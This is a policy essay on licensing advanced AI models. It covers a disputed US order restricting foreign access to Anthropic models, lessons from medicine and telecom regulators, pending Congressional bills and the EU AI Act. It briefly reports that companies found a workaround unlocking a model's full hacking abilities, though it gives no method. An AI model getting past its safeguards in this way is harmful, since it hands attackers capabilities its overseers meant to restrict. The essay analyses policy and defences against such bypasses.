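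- **Capture.** Earlier critics feared that AI companies would capture their regulator. RUSI fears the reverse, that a government will shape what companies offer. A company negotiating alone has little leverage, and official trust can help it win contracts, so it has reasons to comply.

News Times' *No longer a fable, not a myth either* similarly argues that countries outside the US–China rivalry can no longer treat AI as a service to buy abroad when they need it. That is sound advice for India or Brazil, but Rwanda can hardly follow it, and RUSI itself doubts that full independence is achievable.

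Secrecy makes all three problems harder to correct. The US threshold for examining a model is classified, so outsiders can't check whether officials apply it consistently. RUSI contrasts this with the EU, whose AI Office can also demand access to a model, but under published articles of the AI Act. Publishing the exact hacking tests would help developers train for them and show attackers what officials fear most. That is a fair reason to keep the test questions secret, but not the criteria or the procedure.

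### The June order under the four tests

The two sides dispute whether the June order, which barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reduced any harm. A source quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's own tests suggested otherwise, because weaker models found the same flaws. The company also says that the Commerce Department's AI testers later judged both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the order probably prevented very little harm, although officials could not be sure of that on 12 June.

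The order fails the second test more clearly. The new filter that blocks the technique was a much narrower remedy, though it took more than two weeks to build, test and agree on. In the meantime, the government could have asked Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 alone, since a bypass of Fable's safeguards was no reason to cut off vetted partners who already had Mythos 5. Anthropic also argued that every safeguard in the industry has some narrow weakness, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases.

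The order ended after 18 days, but customers had no known end date to plan around. DW reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic accepted several commitments, including one to look for security problems proactively.

Anthropic had something like an appeal, since it met with officials daily, but at first it had little to respond to. It said in its 12 June statement that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Customers had no part in those meetings. An American company could at least sue, as Legion did, but a hospital in Nairobi could hardly have done so in 18 days.

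People who accept all of this can still disagree about the order, partly because they differ on how to act on an unlikely danger. Suppose a broad bypass would cause $10 billion of damage. An official who thinks there is a 2% chance of one should accept a shutdown that costs up to $200 million, but at 0.1% the limit falls to $10 million. Anthropic expects someone to find a broad bypass eventually, so neither estimate is absurd.

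Another dispute is over who failed to cooperate. Officials told Fox Business that Anthropic brushed off their first warnings, while a source close to the company said it never refused to fix anything and got no details in the first call. The government has a better excuse for a broad order if it asked for a narrow fix and was ignored than if it never explained the problem.

People also disagree about what a government owes foreigners. Many think it should put its own citizens first and give less weight to harm to users abroad. But the order also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was testing Anthropic's models, and those tests help find the kind of weakness that worried the US government.

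## Licence terms that keep access wide

A safety licence can be much less blunt than the June order. Regulators of medicines, phone networks and financial services have spent decades adjusting licence terms, partly to admit applicants the basic rule would exclude, and researchers have measured some of the results. Most of these terms have drawbacks, such as weaker protection or extra work for the regulator.

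### Thresholds that spare low-risk models

The FDA, the US medicines regulator, also sorts medical devices into three classes. Most devices in the lowest class, such as bandages, can go on sale without review. Makers of devices in the middle class usually have to show that theirs resembles one already on the market, and only the highest class, which includes pacemakers, needs full approval. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, examined 113 of the most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009. Devices exempt from review accounted for 7% of them, fully approved devices for 19%, and devices cleared because they resembled an existing one for 71%.

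The exemption seems to have done little harm. The middle route's share partly reflects how many devices use it, but some of those devices belonged in the top class. DePuy's metal-on-metal hip implants, which the company recalled in 2010, reached American patients through the middle route.

An AI model is hard to classify because its abilities may become clear only after training. Computing power is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to danger. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, like those for laboratories that handle germs. Within six months, government agencies would publish the levels and the safeguards each requires. A capable AI tutor with no special hacking ability would then need few safeguards, however much computing power its training took.

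Somebody has to test a model to find its level, though, so even a harmless model could incur testing costs. A regulator could use computing power or spending to decide which models to test, then use the test results to decide which need a licence.

Thresholds based on company size can also change how companies behave. French firms face extra labour rules once they have 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found an unusual number of firms just below that size. An AI company could hold down its spending, or split its work between two companies, to avoid needing a licence.

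### Fees that grow with the applicant

In the year to September 2026, the FDA charged $4,682,003 to review a new drug application with clinical data. That is 23% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $20 million, and 0.02% for one with $20 billion. A company with fewer than 500 employees and no drug on the market can get the fee waived for its first application, and drugs for rare diseases are generally exempt.

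The EU's medicines regulator, the EMA, charges less than €1 million to review a typical new medicine. Since 2005 it has had a scheme for small companies that has included lower fees for scientific advice and the option to pay for the review after the decision. To qualify, a company must be established in the European Economic Area, so a small Indian firm would first need an office there.

A small company that gets a fee waiver for its first drug may owe the full fee for its second once the first is approved. The FDA's annual fees for makers of generic drugs rise more gradually. Companies with up to five approved products pay 10% of the full rate, and those with six to 19 pay 40%.

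There is little evidence on how many applicants drug-fee waivers add, but the effect of easier entry has been measured outside medicine, in Portugal. In 2005 the country cut the cost of registering a company from about €2,000 to under €400, and the time from several weeks to about an hour. *Do Entry Regulations Deter Entrepreneurship and Job Creation?* (Branstetter, Lima and colleagues, 2014) found that more people started firms, but the extra firms were typically small and less likely to survive. Cheaper entry therefore adds suppliers, though not necessarily strong ones, so a safety regulator has reason to lower its fee while still requiring applicants to pass its safety test.

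Lower fees widen access only if fees are the obstacle. Applying for Anthropic's vetted access is free, and the 10-person testing firm in the earlier example spent its $11,500 on certificates, checks and staff time. The fee could matter more for a developer's licence. If it were 0.1% of annual AI spending, a company that spends $10 billion would pay $10 million and one that spends $5 million would pay $5,000, so the large company would in effect pay for the small one's review. The regulator would then depend on a handful of companies for its income, which increases the risk of regulatory capture unless the government also funds it from taxes.

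### Deadlines, and what happens when the regulator misses one

When Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in 1992, the agency agreed in return to goals for how quickly it would review drugs. The goals are now ten months for a standard review and six for a priority one. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper estimate of the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons was 56,000 years of life.

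Deadlines may also make reviewers rush. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched in the last two months before the deadline, and that drugs approved then had more safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. Even if the finding is right, the estimates of years of life suggest that patients gained more from faster reviews than they lost.

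If the FDA misses its target date for reviewing a drug, the drug stays off the market while the review continues. Before 1962, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected or extended its review. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer who handled thalidomide, kept the drug out by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the clock. Automatic approval would be just as risky for an AI model that might help someone make a pathogen. But if the model stays blocked until the regulator acts, the regulator faces no consequence for being slow.

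A compromise would be to refund the fee when the regulator is late, publish the delay, and let the applicant serve a limited group of users in the meantime. This would work only for a model that has already passed a basic danger test.

Deadlines also require enough staff to meet them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a plan to delay releases until the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has assessed them. It argues that the requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allowed, and that the centre would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

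The institute counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released a model every two months, CAISI would receive 30 a year. A team that takes a month per model can review 12 a year, so two teams would review 24 and leave six waiting. By the end of the first year, a new applicant would wait three months for its review to begin, and the wait would grow by three months each year. A third team would clear the queue. If CAISI hired nobody and met its deadlines by reviewing the best-known companies first, all of the delay would fall on smaller developers.

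### Provisional licences

A provisional licence lets people use a product while its maker collects the remaining evidence. Since 1992 the FDA has granted "accelerated approval" to some drugs for serious diseases based on early signs, such as a shrinking tumour, and required trials afterwards to confirm that patients benefit.

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 uses of cancer drugs to which the FDA gave accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. More than five years later, further trials had shown a clinical benefit for 43% of them, yet the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval. Some patients got useful drugs years early, while others took drugs that had not been shown to help them.

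Provisional approval can also be slow to end. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. A large trial showed in 2019 that the drug didn't work, but it stayed on the market until 2023. A provisional AI licence should therefore expire on a fixed date unless the developer or user supplies the missing evidence, so that nobody has to win a dispute to end it.

The developer of a hosted model could quickly gather evidence about a new licensee. It could give a security firm with no track record six months of capped access and check the firm's activity for signs of attacks. If the firm turned out to be a front, the developer could cut it off in minutes. This would not work for open weights, which a developer can't withdraw.

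### Reasons for refusal, and an appeal

Applicants can decide whether to apply if they know the criteria, and can fix problems if they know why a regulator refused them. Sacks, Shamsuddin and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, examined 302 new drug applications from 2000 to 2012. The FDA approved 151 at the first attempt and eventually approved 71 (47%) of the other 151, after a median delay of 435 days. Many of the companies it first turned down needed more trials or better data, and couldn't have known which without the FDA's explanation.

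AI vetting could work the same way at much lower cost, because applicants are more likely to be missing a document than a clinical trial. A company can reasonably keep secret the signs it uses to spot fraud, but it has less reason to hide which certificates it accepts, or that it refused a firm because a registration number didn't match.

Appeals tend to favour those who can afford them. Suppose a company wrongly refuses access to 50 large firms and 50 small ones. If 40 large firms and ten small ones appeal, and half the appeals in each group succeed, 20 large firms and five small ones get access. A short form, a free second review and a decision within two weeks would help small firms more than a right to go to court. The reviewer should have had no part in the refusal.

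### Help for small and foreign applicants

Regulators can also help applicants meet the standard. The EMA sells companies scientific advice on which trials it will expect. *Factors associated with success of market authorisation applications* (Regnstrom, Koenig and colleagues, 2010) found that larger companies were more likely to win approval. Getting advice made no clear difference by itself, but companies that followed it were much more likely to win approval. Some may have ignored it because they couldn't afford the trials it called for, so advice may not be enough without funding.

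In 2023 the British government offered some small charities and legal aid firms about 20 hours of free expert help to get a Cyber Essentials certificate, which shows that an organisation has basic cybersecurity defences. A similar offer could cover the certificates that an AI company accepts. It would cost little per firm, and the firm would end up better protected even if the AI company refused it access.

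Foreign applicants whose country has no searchable company register have difficulty proving that their firm exists. A national cyber agency, a central bank or a university could confirm that the firm is real and does the work it describes. But some governments would refuse to vouch for dissidents, or would vouch for their own spies. Accepting several kinds of sponsor would help dissidents. The AI company would still have to make its own checks to catch spies.

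### Duties to serve places a supplier would skip

The terms above help people who apply, while a coverage obligation is meant for people whom no supplier has tried to serve. Phone networks have the longest record with such obligations. When Germany auctioned mobile spectrum in 2010, the licences for the 800 MHz band, which carries signals over long distances, required operators in each state to reach 90% of the people in small communities before building in larger ones. Bidders still paid about €3.6 billion for the band. Villages that had waited years for fast internet got the new 4G service early.

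Rwanda's regulator also required an operator to build in rural areas. Björkegren (2019), in *The Adoption of Network Goods*, used four and a half years of records from nearly all of the country's mobile subscribers to estimate what people would have done without the extra towers. The requirement lowered the operator's profits but increased the total benefit to society. Part of the gain went to people who already had phones, because they could call relatives in the countryside. An AI assistant has less of this network effect, so the case for making a company serve an unprofitable area is somewhat weaker for AI.

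Obligations can also drive bidders away. In 2008 the US Federal Communications Commission offered a block of spectrum whose buyer would have to build a national network for both customers and emergency services, reaching 99.3% of the population within ten years. The only bid was $472 million, below the reserve price of about $1.3 billion, so the block went unsold. Bidders also faced uncertain negotiations with the emergency services, so the coverage target may not have been the main deterrent.

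Operators may also accept an obligation and then miss it. Germany's later licences required coverage of 98% of households by the end of 2019, and Telefónica fell far short. The regulator gave the company another year and threatened fines. Revoking the licence would have cut off millions of customers, so the threat to do so was hardly credible.

A flat obligation weighs most on small suppliers, much as a flat fee does. If serving a remote region would lose $10 million, a company that expects to earn $30 million elsewhere in the country will accept the duty and keep $20 million, while a newcomer that expects to earn $8 million will stay out. The regulator can exempt newcomers until they reach a certain size, or pay for the service directly. In the 1990s, Chile paid for rural payphones by awarding subsidies to whichever company asked for least. About $2 million of public money attracted roughly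 $40 million of private investment, partly because some companies asked for no subsidy at all.

In 2020 California's regulator, the CPUC, made better transport for low-income and disadvantaged communities one of the goals of its driverless taxi programme. Companies must report how many trips begin or end in disadvantaged communities and how they serve passengers who use wheelchairs, but they don't have to reach any target. The state identifies disadvantaged communities from pollution and poverty figures for each census tract.

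A reporting duty is unlikely to keep a company out of a market as big as California. It is unclear whether the duty has widened service, because companies have kept most of the local detail from the public. Quarterly citywide ride totals by income group would reveal little to competitors and would show whether poorer areas get a smaller share of rides than their share of residents.

The state went further with Uber and Lyft. It charges them ten cents a ride to improve service for wheelchair users, and lets them keep some of the money if they provide that service themselves. A robotaxi company could similarly be required to serve a listed set of neighbourhoods or pay someone else to do so.

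A coverage obligation on ordinary AI assistants would be a poor use of a safety licence, because electricity and income affect access more than supply does. It makes more sense for restricted models, where the developer decides who has access. A licence could require the developer to offer a defensive product built on its restricted model, such as a code scanner, in a set number of lower-income countries within a year. Banks there would have to be able to afford it, or the developer could meet the duty with an offer that nobody takes up.

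### Recognising another country's AI tests

Reliance shortened the wait for medicines, and it could also spare AI developers a separate review in every country. National AI institutes already test models together, though this is still some way from reliance. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Both institutes also belong to an international network that includes Kenya, Singapore and Japan.

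Countries would first need tests that give comparable results. A model's score on a hacking test depends on the tools it has, the number of attempts and the skill of the people prompting it, so two honest institutes could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. They would have to agree on the method as well as the questions, and repeat some of each other's tests to see whether the results match. They can keep the questions secret from developers but would have to share them with each other. The classified US threshold is a serious obstacle because a foreign regulator can't rely on a pass mark it has never seen.

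The institutes would also need to test the same model. African medicine regulators worried that the product reaching them might differ from the one that others had approved. The worry is greater with AI, because a developer can change the filters around a model without changing its weights. A certificate would have to name the version, its safeguards and the uses it covers, and lapse after a major change. The US institute might test a version with safeguards lifted while a foreign one tests only the public version. This could easily happen, since Anthropic reportedly left the British institute out of pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1.

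Building trust between regulators may take the longest. The European Union and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but never fully put the agreement into practice. They began again in 2014 by observing each other's inspections, and the FDA finished assessing the EU's member states in 2019. AI institutes could start with a narrow subject, such as whether a model's filters block requests about pathogens, and widen it as they gain experience.

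Rwanda would gain more than Britain from recognising foreign safety assessments, because Britain can test models itself. Without its own testers, Rwanda could rely on a published assessment and focus on what foreign institutes neglect, such as whether safeguards work in Kinyarwanda. It should keep the right to refuse a model, because it may disagree with a foreign institute about how much risk is acceptable.

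### The three bills in Congress

The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would all let a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up an evaluation regime for advanced models, but they differ in how they treat small developers, delays and emergencies.

The FRONTIER bill has the most detailed published terms. The July text has three tiers and is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The table is based on the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which counts spending by affiliated companies over the previous 36 months.

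| Tier | Who falls in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass a yearly independent audit; register |
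| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed outside body for continuing assessment |

These tiers would spare small firms most of the cost. Someone who adapts an existing model on a modest budget has no duties, and the bill counts affiliates together so that a company cannot avoid duties by splitting itself up. But a company reaches a higher tier only if it meets both the revenue and the spending tests, so a laboratory that spends $12 billion and sells nothing would stay in the lowest tier, however dangerous its model. The bill lets the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less than 10^26 operations, the regulator could not bring those models under the bill without a new law.

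The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day doesn't vary with company size. One day at the maximum would cost a company with $50 million in annual revenue 2% of that revenue, and a company with $5 billion 0.02%. Judges or officials could impose less, so the burden on a small firm would depend on their discretion.

FRONTIER's emergency powers have more safeguards than those the government used in June. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as one that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days, and a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and what the developer must do to end it, and the developer would normally get notice and a chance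 to fix the problem first. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a fast-track hearing, and a court could then review it.

Under these terms, the June order's 18 days would have fallen within the 45-day limit, but Anthropic would have received written reasons. For weapons, the bill's definition covers only help that isn't otherwise publicly available, so Anthropic's finding that weaker models could match the reported results would have been central to the case. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce might still have argued that its export order rested on military intelligence concerns and fell outside that rule. Customers would have had no hearing of their own.

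The bill gives the regulator 180 days to write each of three sets of rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates the post responsible for writing them. A new office with one appointee could easily miss those deadlines, and the outside bodies meant to assess the largest developers can't get licences until the rules exist.

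Of the three, only MONITOR would make every advanced model wait for approval. This need not widen the gap between countries if developers release their models worldwide once approved. Its effect on smaller developers would depend on how quickly they could get tested. MONITOR and FRONTIER both rely on independent verification organisations, according to Hashim and colleagues, while SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside the companies.

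The number of private testers could grow with demand, but they would have to charge, and the largest developers could book them first. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with about five developers to cover, government testers might be faster and more independent. Small developers would also not have to pay for government testers. The White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, which may give an early indication of how many capable testers exist.

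SAFE AI is the most demanding of the three and currently the only one with sponsors from both parties. Its evaluators would test a model before internal use and before release, which would address the problem of powerful models that only a company's own staff can use. It would also let CAISI limit how fast developers' models gain capabilities. Slower progress in the best models would give poorer users more time to catch up, but it could also delay the cheaper models that usually follow them.

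SAFE AI would give the Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, while most of its other measures would start after 18 months. This is a risk to access because, in the meantime, the government could stop a model without the routine tests that might have made stopping it unnecessary. The sponsors promise due process, but they are still drafting the text and asking for comments.

The three bills all leave room for stricter state laws. Celeste Maloy, SAFE AI's Republican sponsor, said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Earlier proposals would have restricted states instead. A June draft included a three-year block on state laws about AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and the July FRONTIER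 bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reports.

Fifty separate state licences would multiply a developer's costs, as separate national licences would. A state could also refuse a model that its neighbours allow, as Massachusetts does with driverless taxis. Congress could avoid much of this by requiring states to accept one federal set of test results while letting each state decide how to act on them.

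The FRONTIER summary does not require developers to offer a model anywhere, or to publish how many applicants they refuse for vetted access. The reports it describes cover the model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risks. Including the number of vetted users by country and income group would add one line.

### Thresholds and sandboxes in the EU

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of FRONTIER's threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold or accept a developer's argument that one above it is safe. These powers make the Act less likely than a fixed threshold to miss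 risky models or burden safe ones, although a small developer may need lawyers to make the argument.

The Act comes closer to licensing in its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets public benefits. The supplier must complete a conformity assessment before sale. Suppliers can usually do this themselves, though some biometric systems may need an outside body. One assessment is valid in all 27 EU countries, so suppliers don't have to recover its cost from sales in a single small country. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties, partly because technical standards weren't ready. Until the standards are finished, companies can't show that they meet them, and large companies can more easily bear the cost of guessing what they will require.

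Small firms can file simpler technical documents, and the bodies that assess them must take their size into account when setting fees. For most breaches, a small firm's maximum fine is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, while a large company's is the higher. If the limits are €15 million or 3%, a small firm with turnover of €10 million therefore faces a maximum fine of €300,000. This lower cap does not apply to the separate fines for developers of general-purpose models.

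The Act also requires each member state to set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test a product under official supervision before selling it. Britain's financial regulator pioneered the idea in 2016. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, found that firms entering the British sandbox raised 15% more capital afterwards than firms that had not yet entered, and that the effect was stronger for small and young firms. Investors apparently took admission as a sign of quality. But the regulator accepted only 50 of 146 applicants in the first two rounds, so a sandbox may help the firms it admits at the expense of those it turns away.

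Small companies can generally use the EU AI Act's regulatory sandboxes for free, but those with an office or branch in the EU get priority over, for example, a startup based only in Nairobi. Suppliers from outside the EU must generally also appoint a representative there, a fixed cost that European competitors don't have. The Act therefore lowers the burden for small European firms more than for small foreign ones. Giving firms from low-income countries the same priority would take up a few sandbox places a year.

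### Seven terms for a hacking-model licence

Suppose a government licenses the use of an AI model with strong hacking abilities. A thousand honest organisations want to use it to find flaws in their own systems or their clients'. Under strict terms, 400 get access and 600 don't. The government then adds seven terms:

1. **Scope.** Nobody needs a licence for a product that scans the customer's own code and returns only suggested fixes.
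2. **Cost.** The fee is 0.1% of annual revenue, and applicants may submit a supervised skills test in place of a commercial certificate.
3. **Deadline.** The regulator decides within 30 days. If it is late, it refunds the fee and gives an applicant who has passed an identity check limited access until it decides.
4. **Trial period.** An organisation with no track record may use the model for six months, with a cap on use and full logging. Access then ends unless the regulator renews it.
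5. **Reasons and appeal.** Every refusal names the missing evidence. A different official reviews any appeal within 14 days, free of charge.
6. **Foreign checks.** An identity or skills check by a listed foreign agency counts. Where no such agency exists, the regulator pays a local university or auditor to do the check.
7. **Coverage.** Within a year, the developer offers a scanning product in 20 lower-income countries at a price set for each, or pays a competitor to do so. Developers with revenue below $50 million are exempt.

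The table uses invented numbers to show whom each term could bring back. Each organisation appears once, under its main obstacle.

| Term | Who was missing | Organisations shut out | Organisations brought back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Those that only want to check their own code | 200 | 200 |
| Cost | Small firms that can't afford the certificates | 100 | 80 |
| Deadline | Firms that gave up waiting | 60 | 40 |
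| Trial period | New firms with nothing to show | 80 | 50 |
| Reasons and appeal | Firms refused by mistake | 40 | 20 |
| Foreign checks | Firms whose documents nobody could verify | 70 | 40 |
| Coverage | Organisations in countries with no supplier | 50 | 25 |
| Total | | 600 | 455 |

Access rises from 400 organisations to 855. The scope term accounts for nearly half of the gain and adds little risk, because users never direct the model. The fee, the deadline and the appeal mainly require money and staff. But an attacker with a new shell company could exploit the trial period or the foreign checks. Together, these two terms restore access for 90 honest organisations. If each avoids $50,000 of damage a year by using the model, the benefit is $4.5 million a year. The two terms are worth having if the additional attackers they let through would cause less damage than that. Logging and quick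 cut-offs might keep the damage below that figure for a model that could help with hacking. If the model could help someone make a pathogen, the regulator should leave both terms out, because one additional attacker could cause far more damage.
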